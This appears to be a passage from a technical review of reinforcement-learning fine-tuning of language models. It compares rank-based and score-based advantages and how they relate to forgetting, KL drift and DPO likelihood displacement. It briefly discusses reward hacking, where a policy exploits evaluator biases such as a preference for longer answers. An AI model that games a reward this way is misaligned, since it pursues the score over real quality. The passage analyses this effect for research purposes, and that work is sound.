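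If preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy can keep winning comparisons without improving. Suppose it produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Counting ties as half a win, C wins 85% of its comparisons with the policy's own responses, A wins 50% and B wins 15%, so training moves the policy toward C. Once C is common, B wins most often, and after that A does again. Ranking a reward model's scores can't cause this, because numbers always form a consistent order.

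Liu and colleagues remove cycles before computing rewards, much as RRC does. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.0 when the rewards were Elo ratings. The difference is within the margin of error.

Some researchers attribute most preference cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) to random errors by the judge. Cycles can also arise without any error. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives an example in which each response beats another on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Removing such a cycle discards information about the trade-offs between those qualities.

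Consistent errors, such as a preference for longer answers, matter more for reward hacking, but Liu and colleagues point out that they don't show up as cycles.

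## Whether rank-only rewards reduce forgetting

No published experiment appears to have compared how well models keep their old abilities when trained on ranks, signs or full scores, with everything else equal. Choi and colleagues tested each GOPO policy only on the kind of task they had trained it for. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from research on why fine-tuned models forget and from how ranking affects those causes.

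### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

The leading account links forgetting to how far training moves the policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For each method they trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left old abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them as it improved performance on the new task.

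To find out why, they used a network small enough to train to convergence under many settings. They first trained it to classify images of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies solved the task perfectly. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34–58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

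Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own responses, so it can only reinforce answers the model already gives sometimes. For rewards of 0 and 1, they prove that under idealized conditions it converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. Staying close seems to matter more for forgetting than the choice of algorithm does, since the small network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when they trained it by imitation on labels chosen to minimize the divergence.

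Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also attribute reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples. They found that supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting if the model regenerated its training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. In a simulation, however, even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

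KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a divergence of 3.0 after imitating its own answers to general knowledge questions. After GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, it lost only 0.9 points at a divergence of 34.9. These divergences come from different prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it is hard to dismiss that the model forgot far less at about ten times the divergence.

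### Challenges from 2026

Part of the gap in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO came from the learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) retested the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from supervised fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learning general knowledge. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points of old abilities. Training on the model's own samples still helped on legal questions, where a self-distillation method lost 5.4 points and supervised fine-tuning lost 9.9.

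GOPO's larger advantages can act like a higher learning rate. If GOPO led to more forgetting than GRPO at the same nominal learning rate, the cause might be its larger steps rather than its use of ranks.

A second challenge concerns where to measure drift. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that

loss of average reward on an old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

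where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. The usual KL penalty measures divergence only on the new task's prompts. A policy could stay close there and still change elsewhere. The bound is loose, since for 100-token responses and rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of just 0.001 per token allows a loss of 0.22.

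Other results are mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the KL account, reporting that safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuning on mathematics moved models further from their starting point. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative correlation on another, though each correlation used only six models. KL divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign, but we can't use it to tell how much a model has forgotten.

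### The closest comparisons of reward forms

Chen and colleagues also compared GRPO with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which they ran with the raw rewards of 0 and 1. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points; a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
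| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

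Changing the advantage greatly affected learning but had little effect on forgetting. On instruction following, training with REINFORCE caused more forgetting and less learning than training with GRPO, so standardizing the rewards did no visible harm. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that GRPO preserved old abilities about as well as a rule that gave correct answers a weight of 1 and ignored wrong ones.

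With rewards of 0 and 1, comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO is nearly a test of ranking. If tied responses share the average of their ranks, GOPO gives the correct answer 2 and each wrong one −0.29 in a group of eight with one correct answer. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, gives them 0.875 and −0.125. GOPO's values are 2.29 times as large however many of the eight answers are correct, so ranking binary rewards is the same as centring them, apart from that constant.

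Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in sequence, using GRPO, Dr. GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. Between learning each task and the end of the sequence, average accuracy fell by 10.9 points with GRPO, 10.6 with Dr. GRPO and 22.5 with supervised fine-tuning. The model's score on outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 51.8 with Dr. GRPO. The comparison is inexact because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length and some of the rewards gave partial credit. Still, the results don't suggest that ranks would make much difference to forgetting when a checker supplies the reward.

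Methods that target drift directly had larger effects. Luo and colleagues cut the 10.9-point loss to 2.4 by switching to a different base algorithm and penalizing changes to the parameters that had moved most during earlier tasks. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adding a reward for low-drift responses helped much more than stabilizing the size of updates across tasks.

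### When ranks raise or lower drift

Rank-only rewards can have a larger effect on forgetting when the original scores are graded. In a simple model where each update changes a response's log probability in proportion to its advantage, the resulting KL divergence is proportional to the mean squared advantage. For example, scores might have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 90% of prompts whose responses are nearly tied, and 3 on the other 10%.

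| Advantage | Mean square, near-tied prompt | Mean square, widely spread prompt | Share of drift from near-tied prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centred | 0.01 | 9 | 1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| GOPO, groups of eight | 1.71 | 1.71 | 90% |

Compared with centring alone, using ranks reduces drift on prompts whose responses have widely spread rewards and increases it on prompts whose rewards are nearly tied. GRPO does the same. GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, which may contribute to its faster KL growth. Otherwise, the two rules differ only in how they divide the update among a prompt's responses.

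As with reward hacking, near-ties between responses should cause lasting drift mainly when a trivial feature, such as length, consistently decides which response ranks higher. This drift should be largest late in training, when most responses to a prompt are about equally good.

The benefit of capping outliers should dominate if a few responses repeatedly get extreme scores for the same wrong reason. The reduction in drift could be very large compared with centring. Compared with GRPO, ranks weaken the push toward such a response by at most 42% in a group of eight, and they push the ordinary responses further apart. The policy learns something from this extra movement if the order of those responses reflects quality, but otherwise it drifts without learning anything useful.

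Ranking can also cause drift in cases where a checker's rewards would not. RLRR, for example, keeps updating the policy on a prompt even when all the answers in the group are correct. The proof by Shenfeld and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes all correct answers earn the same reward.

*Taming the Implicit* (2026) gives a rival account of forgetting, in which the variance of rewards protects old abilities by suppressing aggressive updates on uncertain examples. If so, rank-only rewards could remove some of this protection by discarding the spread of scores. But GRPO already removes most of that spread by dividing by the standard deviation, and Chen and colleagues found little evidence that the form of the advantage explains retention.

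### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO can make even the preferred response less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implied rewards. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and divides that of the rejected one by 1,000, then at β = 0.1 the gap rises from 0 to 0.62 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.43. Displacement can occur, for example, when the two responses share most of their wording, so that an update against one also lowers the other. The lost probability goes to unlabeled responses, which may be better or worse than either.

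Missing strength labels are not the main cause. If a labeler had rated the improvement at 0.62, this outcome would fit Cardinal DPO's objective perfectly, because its loss also depends only on the gap. A strength label can keep the gap from widening without limit, but so can IPO's fixed target.

QRPO addresses the problem more directly by setting a target for each response. The target depends only on the order of the scores, and it makes a top-ranked response more likely than before. A rank-only signal can therefore prevent this fall in probability if the loss sets each response's probability separately.

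Sampling from the current policy should also reduce forgetting. If training makes a bad response more likely, the policy will start to produce it, and the evaluator can then give it a low score. DPO on a fixed dataset lacks this correction. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a related method that also learns from fixed pairs, forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. However, *CapTrack* (2026) reports similar average forgetting for GRPO and DPO, around 4%, in preliminary experiments on legal text, so the advantage of fresh samples may depend on the task.

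### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts with the same reward model, changing only how the advantage is computed. The four versions would use centred scores, standardized scores, equally spaced ranks and signs about the group median. Multiplying each rule's advantages by a constant would give all four the same mean square at the start of training. The constant for centred scores has to be the same for every prompt, because scaling each prompt separately would erase the differences in spread that the experiment is meant to test.

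Testing group sizes of 2, 8 and 64 would show whether the effect depends on the number of responses. With two untied responses, the standardized, rank and sign rules give identical advantages after this rescaling, so any difference between their results would come from ordinary variation between runs. Each rule should also be tested with its own range of learning rates and several training seeds.

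The main runs would have no KL penalty and save checkpoints at fixed levels of KL divergence. If checkpoints with equal divergence differed in old abilities, that would mean the form of the reward affects forgetting in some way other than through how far it moves the policy. Comparing checkpoints of equal quality on the new task, as judged by people or by an evaluator not used in training, would show which rule a developer should choose. The researchers should measure divergence on prompts from old tasks as well as new ones, following Luo and colleagues.

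The old abilities should include coding, mathematics, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues found most of the losses in tasks like these, where the model has to write an answer, and much smaller losses on multiple-choice tests. They also found that using three benchmarks led to the same choice of settings as using their full set of nine categories, so researchers could tune on a few abilities and keep the rest for the final comparison.

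An experiment on a single easy task would probably not detect a difference in forgetting. In the table above, GRPO's drop was 0.2 points or less in five of the six cases, while a 2,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.1 points when the model gets half the answers right. A sequence of unfamiliar tasks, like the one on which GRPO lost 10.9 points, would cause more forgetting to compare. Running the sequence once on prompts with nearly tied scores and once on prompts with occasional extreme errors would test the two predictions separately. Training on ranks should cause more forgetting than training on centred scores in the first case and less in the second.
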